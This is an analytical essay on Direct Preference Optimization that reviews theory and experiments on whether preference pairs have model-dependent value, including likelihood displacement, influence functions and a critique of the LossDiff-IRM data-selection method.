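With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model at 40 has almost finished with the pair, while a model at −20 gives it about 49 times as much weight. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the ratio between the two weights is only 1.4. So the value of $\beta$ determines how much a model's progress on a pair affects what the pair still contributes. (SLiC has a sharp cut-off instead of this gradual decline.)

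The weight measures progress since the start of training, not what the model already knew. Suppose that before training, one model finds the chosen response a million times more probable than the rejected one, and another finds it a million times less probable. If each policy starts as a copy of its own reference model, both margins are zero and both weights are 0.5. The same holds for every pair in the dataset, so the first DPO update in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) has a constant factor of one half. Early in training, two models with the same settings therefore learn different things from a pair because the direction of the update differs.

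### Where the direction leads

A small step along $g_w - g_l$ changes the log-probability of any response $z$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m_\theta)\big)\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(z \mid x),\; g_w-g_l\big\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The formula also works for responses to other prompts. A pair therefore affects responses that it doesn't contain, and the size of the effect depends on how the model represents them. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of overlap, measured against a validation set, to estimate whether a pair is useful.

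The formula can be applied to the pair's own responses. Leaving out the common factor, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by $\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle$, and that of the rejected response by $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2$. The gap between them grows by $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, but the chosen response still becomes less probable whenever $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$.

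Suppose two invented models have two parameters each. In model A, $g_w = (1,1)$ and $g_l = (-1,1)$, so the log-probability of the chosen response rises by 2 and that of the rejected response falls by 2. In model B, $g_w = (1,1)$ and $g_l = (2,1)$, so the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 1 and that of the rejected response falls by 2. Both models have learned to favour the chosen response over the rejected one, but model B has also become less likely to write the chosen response.

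Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall likelihood displacement and show it in a very simple setting. They had three models agree or disagree with statements using a single token. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt at a time and averaged the results over ten prompts. The table gives the probability of the preferred token before DPO and at the point of its largest fall.

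| Model | "Yes" over "No" | "No" over "Never" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.65 → 0.44 |

For Llama-3-8B, preferring "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03.

These drops in probability were mostly harmless when "Yes" was preferred over "No", because the probability went to variants such as "yes". When "No" was preferred over "Never", the two responses were so similar that part of the probability went to "Yes" or "yes", which mean the opposite of both, even though the label was correct.

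When each response is a single token, the same pair can shift probability to different tokens in two models because their output layers store different vectors $W_z$ for each token $z$. Razin and colleagues prove that other tokens gain log-probability in proportion to $\langle W_z, W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}\rangle$, up to a constant that is the same for all. If "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, including much of their negative meaning. The remaining vector can point towards unrelated or opposite tokens.

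For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score, CHES, from the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors that it computes as it reads a response. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This is the same condition under which the probability of a chosen response falls, with embeddings in place of gradients. Razin and colleagues computed the score for every pair in UltraFeedback, separately for each model, and ran DPO on subsets of 512 pairs with low, medium and high scores. The log-probability of the chosen responses rose when scores were low, and fell further the higher the scores were.

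Computing the score requires running the model, but many pairs may still score similarly across models. The embeddings of current models mostly have positive inner products, and a longer response adds more of them to the sum. High-scoring pairs therefore often have a rejected response that is longer than the chosen one, a difference that can be measured without running the model.

Displacement can make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts when it trains on pairs of its own similar responses. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as better. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Since each model trained on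 its own answers, the experiment can't show how identical data would affect the two.

### With unlimited data, the starting model drops out

Someone who thinks a preference pair's quality is the same for every model can reply that gradients describe only how a model changes during training. If every model has changed by the same amount by the end, differences along the way don't matter much.

Pan and colleagues prove a result of this kind. For a given prompt, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the share of chosen responses that are $y$, and $\pi_l(y)$ the share of rejected responses that are $y$. Suppose that the dataset draws the two responses of each pair independently. Then for any responses $a$ and $b$, pairs with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected occur in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. DPO's loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly these proportions,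 which requires a margin of

$$m(a,b) = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}.$$

Dividing by $\beta$ gives the change in the log-odds of $a$ against $b$, relative to the reference model. The policy that achieves this for all pairs of responses is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

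The trained model's probability for a response is the reference model's probability times a factor that depends only on the data and $\beta$. Two models trained with the same data and $\beta$ therefore get the same factor, regardless of their earlier training.

Even here, the training configuration matters because $\beta$ sets the exponent. If training on the data triples the odds of one response against another when $\beta$ is 0.1, then at a $\beta$ of 0.01 the exponent is ten times larger and the same data multiply the odds by $3^{10}$, or 59,049.

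Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion for a wider family of objectives, including IPO and SLiC. In all of them the loss depends on the policy only through its log-ratio to the reference model, $f(x,y)$. The best $f$ is the same for every starting point because the reference model doesn't appear in the problem of finding it. Multiplying the reference probabilities by $e^{f}$ and rescaling them to sum to one gives the trained policy. Each data source therefore changes the relative log-probability of two responses by an amount that depends on the source, the loss and $\beta$, and not on the starting policy. Training on several sources therefore also produces the same model in any order.

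Both results assume unlimited data, training that finds the exact minimum, and a policy that can assign any probability to any response. Pan and colleagues also assume that the two responses in a pair are independent, and their ratio makes sense only if every response sometimes appears as chosen and sometimes as rejected. Tamine and colleagues also assume that the number of possible responses is finite, that the starting policy gives each of them a positive probability, and that the best $f$ is finite and unique apart from a constant for each prompt.

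### The same shift can be worth more to one model

Even if these assumptions held, a dataset could still benefit one model more than another. Suppose training on the data triples the odds of a good response. A model that gives a good response 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, which become 3 to 9, or 25%. A model that starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 27 to 1, or 96%. The first gains 15 percentage points and the second 6. A model that starts near 37% would gain the most, about 27 points.

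The ranking of two datasets can also reverse from one model to another if the datasets cover different prompts. Suppose training on dataset 1 triples the odds of a good response to mathematics prompts, training on dataset 2 does the same for writing prompts, and the evaluation contains equal numbers of both. A model that answers each mathematics prompt well 40% of the time and each writing prompt well 95% of the time would gain 27 points on mathematics from dataset 1, but 3 points on writing from dataset 2. A model with the opposite strengths would gain more from dataset 2.

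This theory does not as easily explain the strongest kind of dependence, where the same data help one model and harm another. Suppose that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with some reward, that the evaluation uses the same reward, and that the data are unlimited. DPO then ends at the policy that maximises average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. The reference model has zero divergence from itself, so its score on this objective is its average reward. The best policy scores at least as high, and its penalty can't be negative, so its average reward can't be lower than the reference model's, whichever model is used as the reference.

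The guarantee covers whole data sources, not single pairs, since removing one pair from an unlimited supply changes nothing. It also fails if the labels don't match quality. For example, if a judge favours middling answers and can't tell excellent ones from bad ones, training on that judge's labels would improve a model that mostly writes bad answers and harm one that mostly writes excellent answers.

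### Finite data leave the destination open

Real datasets usually label each pair of responses once. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. The chosen response then wins 100% of its recorded comparisons, which the model can match only with an infinite margin, for any value of $\beta$. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows.

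The minimum that DPO approaches is not unique either. Fisch and colleagues show that a policy reaches it by driving the probability of every rejected response to zero while keeping any nonzero probability on each chosen one. The remaining probability can go anywhere, including to responses that aren't in the data. In Pan and colleagues' formula, the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is infinite for a response that appears only as chosen, zero for one that appears only as rejected, and undefined for one that doesn't appear. IPO avoids the infinite margins because its loss is lowest at a margin of ½, but it doesn't determine the probability of missing responses either.

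In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove that responses missing from the data remain a problem for DPO even with unlimited data, because the loss does not constrain how the model divides probability among them. Their probabilities then depend on the starting model and on how it generalises.

A gradient step can change the probability of a response that is absent from the data, because probabilities must sum to one. Pan and colleagues state another theorem, in which this probability stays the same. That would settle the matter more simply, but it can't be right in general. Suppose that a model gives the chosen response 10%, the rejected response 30% and all other responses 60%. If a step raises the chosen response's score by 0.5, lowers the rejected one's by 0.5 and leaves the other scores alone, the probabilities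 after rescaling are 17.4%, 19.2% and 63.4%. The other responses gained probability although no pair contained them.

The proof doesn't account for this because it treats each log-ratio as free to change, without rescaling. In a model with a separate score for every response, only the relative probabilities of the missing responses stay fixed. The result on the optimal policy has a separate proof that doesn't depend on this theorem.

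Kim and colleagues state the same theorem, but their experiment shows its limits. After one step on a single pair, unrelated responses barely changed, while a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more probable. After a step on a batch of pairs, many chosen responses became less probable. They attribute this to correlations in meaning between responses, or in other words, to overlapping gradients.

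### Shared parameters make responses move together

A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so training can't adjust each response's probability separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this alone can make the theory fail, even with unlimited data and exact training. DPO finds the closest fit to the preferences among the policies the model can represent. If no perfect fit exists, comparisons that appear more often have more influence, and the model fits the rare ones less accurately.

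Their example has three responses, a good one, the best one and a poor one, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes the good response more likely and the best one less likely, and no change to $\theta$ can make both more likely.

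Suppose the data contain only comparisons between the good and the poor response, an extreme version of the imbalance that Gopalan and colleagues study. The good response wins 73% of the time, as its reward implies. With $\beta$ at 2, DPO reproduces that rate exactly at $\theta = 0.5$. The table also includes a second, invented model, in which the probabilities of the good and best responses are both proportional to $e^{\theta}$ and that of the poor response to 1, so the good and best responses rise together. This model fits the data equally well, also at $\theta = 0.5$.

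| | Good (2) | Best (3) | Poor (1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models before training | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| First model after training | 50.6% | 18.6% | 30.7% | 1.88 |
| Second model after training | 38.4% | 38.4% | 23.3% | 2.15 |

The two models train on the same pairs, start from the same probabilities, and reach the same loss and margin. Yet one improves and the other gets worse, only because their parameters link the responses differently.

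What a model learns from a pair also depends on the rest of the dataset. If all three comparisons were equally common, the first model would move the other way and the best response would gain. A model with a free parameter for each response would learn the right order as long as each comparison appeared at all.

A one-parameter model is much more constrained than a real one. Gopalan and colleagues also prove their general results for large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to its starting point, but practitioners often use values between 0.03 and 0.1. The example shows that reversals are possible, but we need experiments to learn how common they are.

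### Early stopping keeps the route relevant

Training usually ends after a few passes over the data, long before the margins approach their limit. Fisch and colleagues point out that $\beta$ can slow DPO's approach to its extreme solutions but can't change what those solutions are. The result therefore depends on when training stops and how fast each model approaches them.

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* gives an exact formula for the first step, in a setting that trains only the output layer. Suppose that the data cover several behaviours. For behaviour $j$, let $b_j$ be the average internal vector of its positive examples minus that of its negative examples, and let $\bar b$ be the average of these differences over all behaviours. The first step improves the model on behaviour $j$ by an amount proportional to

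$$\beta^2\,\eta\;\langle \bar b,\, b_j\rangle.$$

A behaviour improves quickly if the model already separates its positive and negative examples widely, or if the behaviour shares a direction with others in the dataset. With only one behaviour, the improvement grows with the square of the separation, so if one model separates the examples 1.4 times as widely as another, the same data and settings improve the behaviour about twice as much in the first step.

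### How far do real models depart from the theory?

Tamine and colleagues tested their result under ordinary training. They split UltraFeedback into nine parts by prompt source and trained four models (SmolLM, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5) on three, six or all nine parts, one after another. Their main experiments used IPO. They trained each model on the same parts in different orders, then measured how much the resulting models differed in the log-probability gap between better and worse responses on held-out prompts. For comparison, they repeated training in a fixed order with different random seeds.

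Changing the order of the sources never made more than twice as much difference as changing the seed. Adding up the changes from training on each source separately also predicted a model's gaps to within that limit. This supports the theory fairly well, because training on a source starts from a noticeably different policy when that source comes last than when it comes first.

But the starting points in each comparison all come from one base model, so they share an architecture and nearly all their previous training. Their gradients for a given pair are probably much more alike than those of a Llama and a Qwen model. The theory also fits IPO better than DPO, because IPO's margins have a finite target. A more direct test would train unrelated models on the same source and compare how far each one's log-odds move on the same response pairs.

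## Can a pair that helps one model harm another?

Training on a pair can improve one model and make another worse if the models' parameters link responses differently, but the example that showed this used invented models with a single parameter. Zhang and colleagues claim that this also happens in real language models, writing in the abstract of their ICLR 2026 conference paper that "a data pair that benefits one model may harm another". They also propose a method for choosing pairs that suit a given model. The method did well on all five models they tried, but their evidence that the same pair can have opposite effects on different models is much weaker.

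### Estimating the effect of one pair

Influence functions estimate a pair's leave-one-out effect from a single trained model by calculating how the model would change if that pair had slightly more weight in training.

Suppose the parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise the average training loss, $L_{\text{train}}$. Giving pair $d$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum to

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\,\big[L_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(\theta; d)\big],$$

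where $\ell(\theta; d)$ is the loss on that pair. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\hat\theta_\epsilon) = -\epsilon\,\nabla \ell(\hat\theta_\epsilon; d)$. When $\epsilon$ is small, the left side is roughly $H(\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The parameters therefore move by

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla \ell(\hat\theta; d).$$

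The inner product of this movement with the gradient of the validation loss, $L_{\text{val}}$, gives the change in validation loss. It equals $-\epsilon$ times the influence of the pair:

$$\text{IF}(d) = \nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d).$$

A pair with positive influence lowers the validation loss, and one with negative influence raises it. Removing one of $N$ training pairs is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/N$, which raises the validation loss by about $\text{IF}(d)/N$.

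The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries, so nobody can compute and invert it directly. Zhang and colleagues take a common shortcut and replace it with the identity matrix, which leaves an inner product of two gradients:

$$\text{IF}(d) \approx \nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, \nabla \ell(d).$$

If the model takes one small gradient step on the pair, the validation loss falls by about the learning rate times the inner product. The inner product therefore estimates the pair's effect on the current model in the next step, which may differ from its effect over a whole training run.

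For DPO, the inner product becomes

$$\text{IF}(d) \approx \beta^2\big(1-\sigma(m_\theta)\big)\Big\langle \frac{1}{|D_{\text{val}}|}\sum_i \big(1-\sigma(m_\theta^{(i)})\big)\big(g_w^{(i)}-g_l^{(i)}\big),\; g_w-g_l\Big\rangle,$$

where $i$ runs over the pairs in the validation set $D_{\text{val}}$. The factor in front is always positive, so the sign depends only on whether the pair pushes the parameters in roughly the same direction as the validation pairs do on average. Both directions depend on the model, so nothing in the formula prevents a pair from having positive influence in one model and negative influence in another.

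Zhang and colleagues call the inner product "exact" when they compare it with scores that take less compute, but leaving out the Hessian can change the sign of the estimated influence. Suppose a model has two parameters, the validation gradient is $(1, 1)$ and the gradient of the pair is $(3, -2)$. The inner product is 1, so the pair looks helpful. If the training loss has curvature 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, the influence with the Hessian is $0.3 - 2 = -1.7$, and the pair looks harmful. Influence functions can also fail with the Hessian included. According to *Error Norm Truncation* (2023), Basu and colleagues found in 2021 that the estimates can fail when a neural network is too deep.

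### Why keep the middle of the ranking?

Zhang and colleagues tested which influence scores indicate good training data in a small experiment with 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They used two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B. After SFT, they trained each model on the 5,000 pairs with DPO for five passes. After each pass, they computed the influence of every training pair, sorted the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training separately on each third.

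If influence measured usefulness, the top third should have worked best, but the middle third did. Both models showed the same pattern on the test pairs:

- With the bottom third, the loss rose and the average margin fell below zero, so the models came to favour the rejected responses.
- With the middle third, the loss fell steadily and the margin rose.
- With the top third, the loss fell at first and then rose, although the margin kept rising.

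The loss and the average margin can rise together. Suppose two test pairs both have a margin of 1, which gives an average loss of 0.31. If further training moves the margins to 5 and −1, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss also doubles, to 0.66, because the loss on the first pair falls by only about 0.3 while the loss on the second rises by 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the top third makes a model overfit to a narrow set of preferences.

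Their truncated influence function (TIF) therefore keeps a pair only if its influence lies between two thresholds:

$$\delta_{\text{small}} < \text{IF}(d) < \delta_{\text{large}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for dropping the pairs with the highest influence scores. Validation labels contain errors, so each score is the true influence plus some error, and the error tends to be larger for pairs with large gradients. This makes the highest scores less trustworthy. But if the errors were symmetric and about equally large for every pair, the highest-scoring pairs would still be the best ones on average. So the argument works only if large gradients are strongly linked to large errors, which the paper doesn't establish.

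The curves suggest a simpler explanation. Influence predicts the effect of the next step, and training on the top third did lower the loss at first. The prediction failed later, after many steps in similar directions. Truncation may mostly correct for using a one-step estimate to choose data for hundreds of steps.

The middle third may also have looked better because training on it changes the model less. A pair that the model has already learned well has a large margin and near-zero influence, so it hardly changes the model. Zhang and colleagues note that such pairs fall in the middle of the ranking, and they count them as high-quality. Training on the top third with a lower learning rate, or stopping earlier, would show how much of the difference comes from the pairs themselves.

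The bottom third clearly harms both models, and it may contain many of the same pairs for both. A reversed label should have negative influence in nearly any model, and the audit by Djuhera and colleagues cast doubt on 20–30% of UltraFeedback's labels, so wrong labels alone could fill much of the bottom third. If they do, the probe mostly detects an already known defect that doesn't depend on the model.

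### Two cheaper scores

Computing the influence of 5,000 pairs for Llama-3.2-1B took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU. The full UltraFeedback training set is ten times as large, and the models that developers use are larger too. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for scores they could compute without gradients.

The loss difference compares the current model, $\theta$, with a copy that has had additional training on the validation set, $\theta_{\text{val}}$:

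$$\text{LossDiff}(d) = \ell(\theta; d) - \ell(\theta_{\text{val}}; d).$$

If the copy takes only one gradient step, then $\theta_{\text{val}} = \theta - \eta\nabla L_{\text{val}}$, and a first-order approximation gives

$$\text{LossDiff}(d) \approx \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,\nabla\ell(d) = \eta\,\text{IF}(d).$$

If training on the validation set makes the model better at a pair, then training on that pair should make the model better at the validation set. In practice, the copy of the model trained on the validation set takes many steps, so the two effects are not exactly proportional, but their correlation was 0.77 in Qwen3-0.6B-Base.

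The other score that takes little compute is the implicit reward margin after a short round of DPO. Zhang and colleagues found by experiment that this margin correlates with influence (0.67 in Llama-3.2-1B), and the gradient formula gives a reason to expect this. After one small DPO step from the reference model, the margin of a pair is proportional to the inner product between $g_w - g_l$ and the average direction of the training pairs. Influence uses the average direction of the validation pairs instead, and the two averages should be close when both sets come from UltraFeedback.

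The explanation holds only early in training. Later, well-learned pairs have large margins but small weights, so they have little influence. By the fifth pass, the correlation between margin and influence in Llama-3.2-1B had dropped to 0.06.

LossDiff-IRM, the final method, combines the two scores and keeps only pairs in the middle range of both. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues point out in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* that researchers disagree about whether easy or hard pairs are better to train on. LossDiff-IRM avoids the choice by dropping pairs from both ends.

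The combined method scores the 5,000 pairs in about 5 minutes, while influence takes 10 hours. The 5 minutes includes running the two models on the pairs but not training them, which the user has to do first. Scoring all 48,908 training pairs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama took 2 hours and 14 minutes.

It is harder to tell how closely the low-compute combined method matches influence. Zhang and colleagues use the overlap coefficient, the number of pairs two selections share divided by the size of the smaller one. For Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the combined method and truncated influence was 0.77 after one pass and 0.67 after five. But selections that keep a large part of the data overlap a lot even by chance. After five passes, selecting by margin alone still gave an overlap of 0.55, even though the margin had almost no linear correlation with influence, so chance probably accounts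 for about that much.

Full training runs gave a more reassuring result. Zhang and colleagues computed the influence of every pair in the full training set for Pythia-410M, an old and very small model. Training on the pairs chosen by truncated influence gave a win rate of 85.4% on UltraFeedback prompts, and training on those chosen by the method that needs less compute gave 86.1%.

### Results on five models

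The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and three Pythia models. Each model went through SFT and then two passes of DPO on UltraFeedback-Binarized, with $\beta$ at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues set aside 12,227 pairs for validation and selected from the remaining 48,908. They kept 52% of the pairs for Pythia-1.4B, 56% for Pythia-410M and 64% for the other three models.

They compared the method with training on all 48,908 pairs, with random selection, and with two filters that ignore the policy model. One filter uses the gap between GPT-4's scores for the two responses, and the other uses the gap between a reward model's scores. For a given model, every selection method kept the same share of pairs. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model to its own SFT starting point on 1,000 UltraFeedback test prompts.

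| Model | All pairs | Random | GPT-4 gap | Reward-model gap | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.61 | 74.83 | 80.57 | 82.68 | 83.97 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 61.41 | 61.47 | 62.19 | 64.19 | 67.32 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 70.53 | 68.27 | 72.02 | 75.73 | 79.62 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 65.88 | 67.43 | 70.75 | 70.80 | 78.49 |
| Pythia-410M | 75.25 | 76.03 | 76.78 | 81.48 | 86.14 |

The new method has the highest win rate for all five models. It also comes first for all five on the two other benchmarks, AlpacaEval, with 805 prompts, and Vicuna-Bench, with 80. (Experiments with SLiC instead of DPO gave similar results.)

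Zhang and colleagues quote relative improvements, which look larger than the gains in percentage points. They report that Llama-3.1-8B improves by an average of 13.50% over training on all pairs, but its win rates on the three benchmarks rise by an average of about 9.4 percentage points. They also describe the win rates as length-controlled, but their formula doesn't correct for length, and they only instruct the judge to ignore it.

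A reward-model filter, which doesn't use the policy model, provides much of the benefit. On UltraFeedback prompts, it raises Llama's win rate by 5.1 points, compared with 6.4 for the new method. Across the five models and the two larger benchmarks, the filter achieves about 40% to 80% of the new method's gain. It improves every model on all three benchmarks, as the fixed-quality view would predict.

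The external filters could probably also have been better. They use an OpenAssistant reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, while Pan and colleagues used one with 27 billion. Both filters also select pairs by score gap, although Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters much more. A filter that used a stronger reward model and considered the chosen response's score might reduce the difference in results, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

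A separate comparison on the two 8B models included two partly model-aware rivals: the score that compares external and implicit margins, and RS-DPO, which builds new pairs from the SFT model's own responses. The new method beat the best rival by 2.62% on average and by 6.45% on Llama. If the average weights both models equally, the new method did about 1% worse than the best rival on Qwen.

### How much could tuning and luck explain?

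Zhang and colleagues tuned their method's cut-offs by trying, for each of the two scores, to drop 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the pairs from each end, which makes 16 possible combinations. They plotted the results on the same benchmarks as the main comparison. Picking the best of many runs favours lucky ones. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best-scoring of 16 equally good settings would look about 2.6 points better than it was. The external filters did not have this advantage, because they kept the same share of the data as the new method.

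Some other results suggest that runs vary by a few points. Adding the validation pairs to the training set gave Llama 25% more data of the same kind but lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 78.41 to 73.24. Removing a random 36% of the original training pairs also lowered it, to 75.93. It is hard to see why both adding and removing data would hurt unless the original run was somewhat lucky.

Another experiment supports this. To test how well the method copes with bad validation data, Zhang and colleagues reversed some of the validation labels and repeated the selection. Qwen's win rate on UltraFeedback prompts fell from 67.32 to 63.78 with 10% of the labels reversed, but only to 66.70 with 20% reversed. More reversed labels shouldn't improve the selection, so a difference of about 3 points can apparently arise by chance.

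The new method very likely selects better data than these particular filters, because tuning and luck are unlikely to explain its whole lead. It leads reward-model filtering by only 1.3 points for Llama on UltraFeedback prompts, but by 7.7 points for Pythia-1.4B, and it does better in all 15 comparisons across the five models and three benchmarks.

### Is it the model or the validation set?

Selecting better pairs doesn't necessarily mean tailoring them more closely to the model. The loss difference uses 12,227 labelled validation pairs that the external filters don't use, and this validation set is the same for all five models. GPT-4 produced its labels, as it did for the rest of UltraFeedback. The method may work partly because it finds training pairs that agree with a large collection of GPT-4's other judgements, and such pairs could be good for several models.

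Zhang and colleagues also ran each score on its own, which helps to separate the two explanations. The implicit margin depends only on the policy, the reference model and the pair, while the loss difference also depends on the validation set. These are the win rates on UltraFeedback prompts:

| Model | All pairs | Margin only | Loss difference only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.61 | 76.92 | 82.42 | 83.97 |
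| Qwen3-8B-Base | 61.41 | 61.73 | 64.71 | 67.32 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 70.53 | 75.40 | 76.83 | 79.62 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 65.88 | 74.22 | 75.20 | 78.49 |
| Pythia-410M | 75.25 | 82.58 | 80.64 | 86.14 |

The margin alone helps the Pythia models but makes practically no difference for the two 8B models, where most of the gain appears once the method uses the validation set.

The validation set doesn't have to be very clean or closely matched. Llama still reached 79.02 when 40% of the validation labels were reversed, slightly above the 77.61 from training on all pairs. Adding 10,000 pairs from either of two other datasets to the validation set made little consistent difference to the Pythia models. This tolerance makes the method more practical, but the results don't show how much a pair's score depends on the model rather than on the pair itself.

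### The dropped pairs are worse, but are they harmful?

If the method identifies pairs that are bad for a model, training on only the dropped pairs should give poor results. Zhang and colleagues tried this with both 8B models. They also trained on the validation set alone as a control, since it is a representative sample of UltraFeedback and smaller than the set of dropped pairs. The figures are again win rates against the SFT model.

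| Training data | Number of pairs | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, AlpacaEval | Qwen, UltraFeedback | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected pairs | about 31,300 | 83.97 | 87.08 | 67.32 | 71.52 |
| All training pairs | 48,908 | 77.61 | 78.41 | 61.41 | 63.85 |
| Validation pairs | 12,227 | 72.77 | 73.26 | 61.73 | 67.81 |
| Dropped pairs | about 17,600 | 64.25 | 61.15 | 54.82 | 58.33 |

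The dropped pairs are clearly worse than average. Although they outnumber the validation pairs, they produce win rates 7 to 12 points lower. This is probably the study's best evidence that the method measures something real.

But even after training on only the dropped pairs, both models generally beat their SFT versions, with win rates above 50% from the judge in every comparison but one. The exception is Qwen's 46.88% on Vicuna-Bench, a shortfall equivalent to fewer than three of the 80 prompts. So the dropped pairs are not harmful as a group when a model trains on them alone.

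The dropped pairs seem to be harmful in the leave-one-out sense, because Llama does better when trained on the selected pairs alone than on the selected and dropped pairs together. The same group of pairs can therefore have a positive or negative value, depending on what else is in the dataset. The results don't measure the effect of individual pairs. Some dropped pairs may be harmful, while others may be good pairs that the method dropped by mistake or because they had too much influence.

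### Do different selections mean opposite effects?

Each of these results concerns a single model. Showing that a pair can help one model and harm another requires comparing models, and Zhang and colleagues offer two such comparisons.

On Vicuna-Bench, the GPT-4 filter raises Llama's win rate from 73.75 to 80.31 but lowers Qwen's from 62.14 to 52.19. This is weak evidence that the same scoring rule helps one model and harms the other, because Vicuna-Bench has only 80 prompts and Qwen's fall is equivalent to about eight of them. When the judge rated answers one at a time instead of comparing them, the filter slightly raised Qwen's score on the same benchmark, from 8.21 to 8.28 out of 10. It also made almost no difference to Qwen's win rate on the two larger benchmarks (+0.78 and −0.04 points).

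Qwen's win rate on Vicuna-Bench also fell to 52.50 when Zhang and colleagues added the validation pairs to the training set. Those pairs are a representative sample of UltraFeedback, so the drop more plausibly reflects the benchmark's small size than harm from the data. The remaining difference is that GPT-4 filtering helps Llama by about 3 points on the larger benchmarks and barely helps Qwen, which is the weakest kind of dependence on the model.

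The other comparison is between the pairs the method selects for each model. Selections for two Pythia models overlap more than selections for models from different families. This shows that the method's choices vary between models and that the variation is not pure noise. It falls far short of showing that a pair can help one model and harm another.

Two selections that each keep most of the pairs must overlap to some extent. If each keeps 64%, their overlap coefficient can't be lower than 0.44, and it would be about 0.64 if the selections were unrelated. A coefficient of 0.7 would therefore mean that the selections were nearly unrelated, even though it might sound like broad agreement. Interpreting the coefficient also requires knowing how much two selections for the *same* model overlap when the warm-up training uses different random seeds. If repeated selections for Llama shared only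 80% of their pairs, a Llama selection and a Qwen selection would be unlikely to share more.

The training configuration also differs between the families. Training updated all the parameters of the Pythia models, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The two 8B models were trained with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones, at a learning rate 400 times as high. The greater overlap among the Pythia models may partly result from their shared settings. That would still fit the dependence view, which includes the training configuration, but it wouldn't show that differences between the models themselves change which data is useful.

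The method drops pairs from both ends of each model's influence ranking. If a pair has moderately positive influence in Llama and very high influence in Qwen, the method could keep it for Llama and drop it for Qwen, even though by this estimate one step on it would help Qwen more. A pair may also fall just inside a cut-off for one model and just outside it for the other, so that the selections differ although the pair has nearly the same value for both.

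Zhang and colleagues repeat in their conference slides that a pair that benefits one model may harm another. The influence formula allows this, and with tens of thousands of pairs it would be surprising if the sign of a pair's influence never differed between two models. But the overlap figures don't measure how many pairs change sign or how much harm those pairs do, and both matter for selecting data.

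### Swapping the selections

A direct test would be to train each model on the pairs selected for another. Zhang and colleagues did not do this, although they had already selected pairs for each model and trained it on them. For Llama and Qwen, the test would take only two more runs per training method, one training Llama on Qwen's pairs and the other training Qwen on Llama's.

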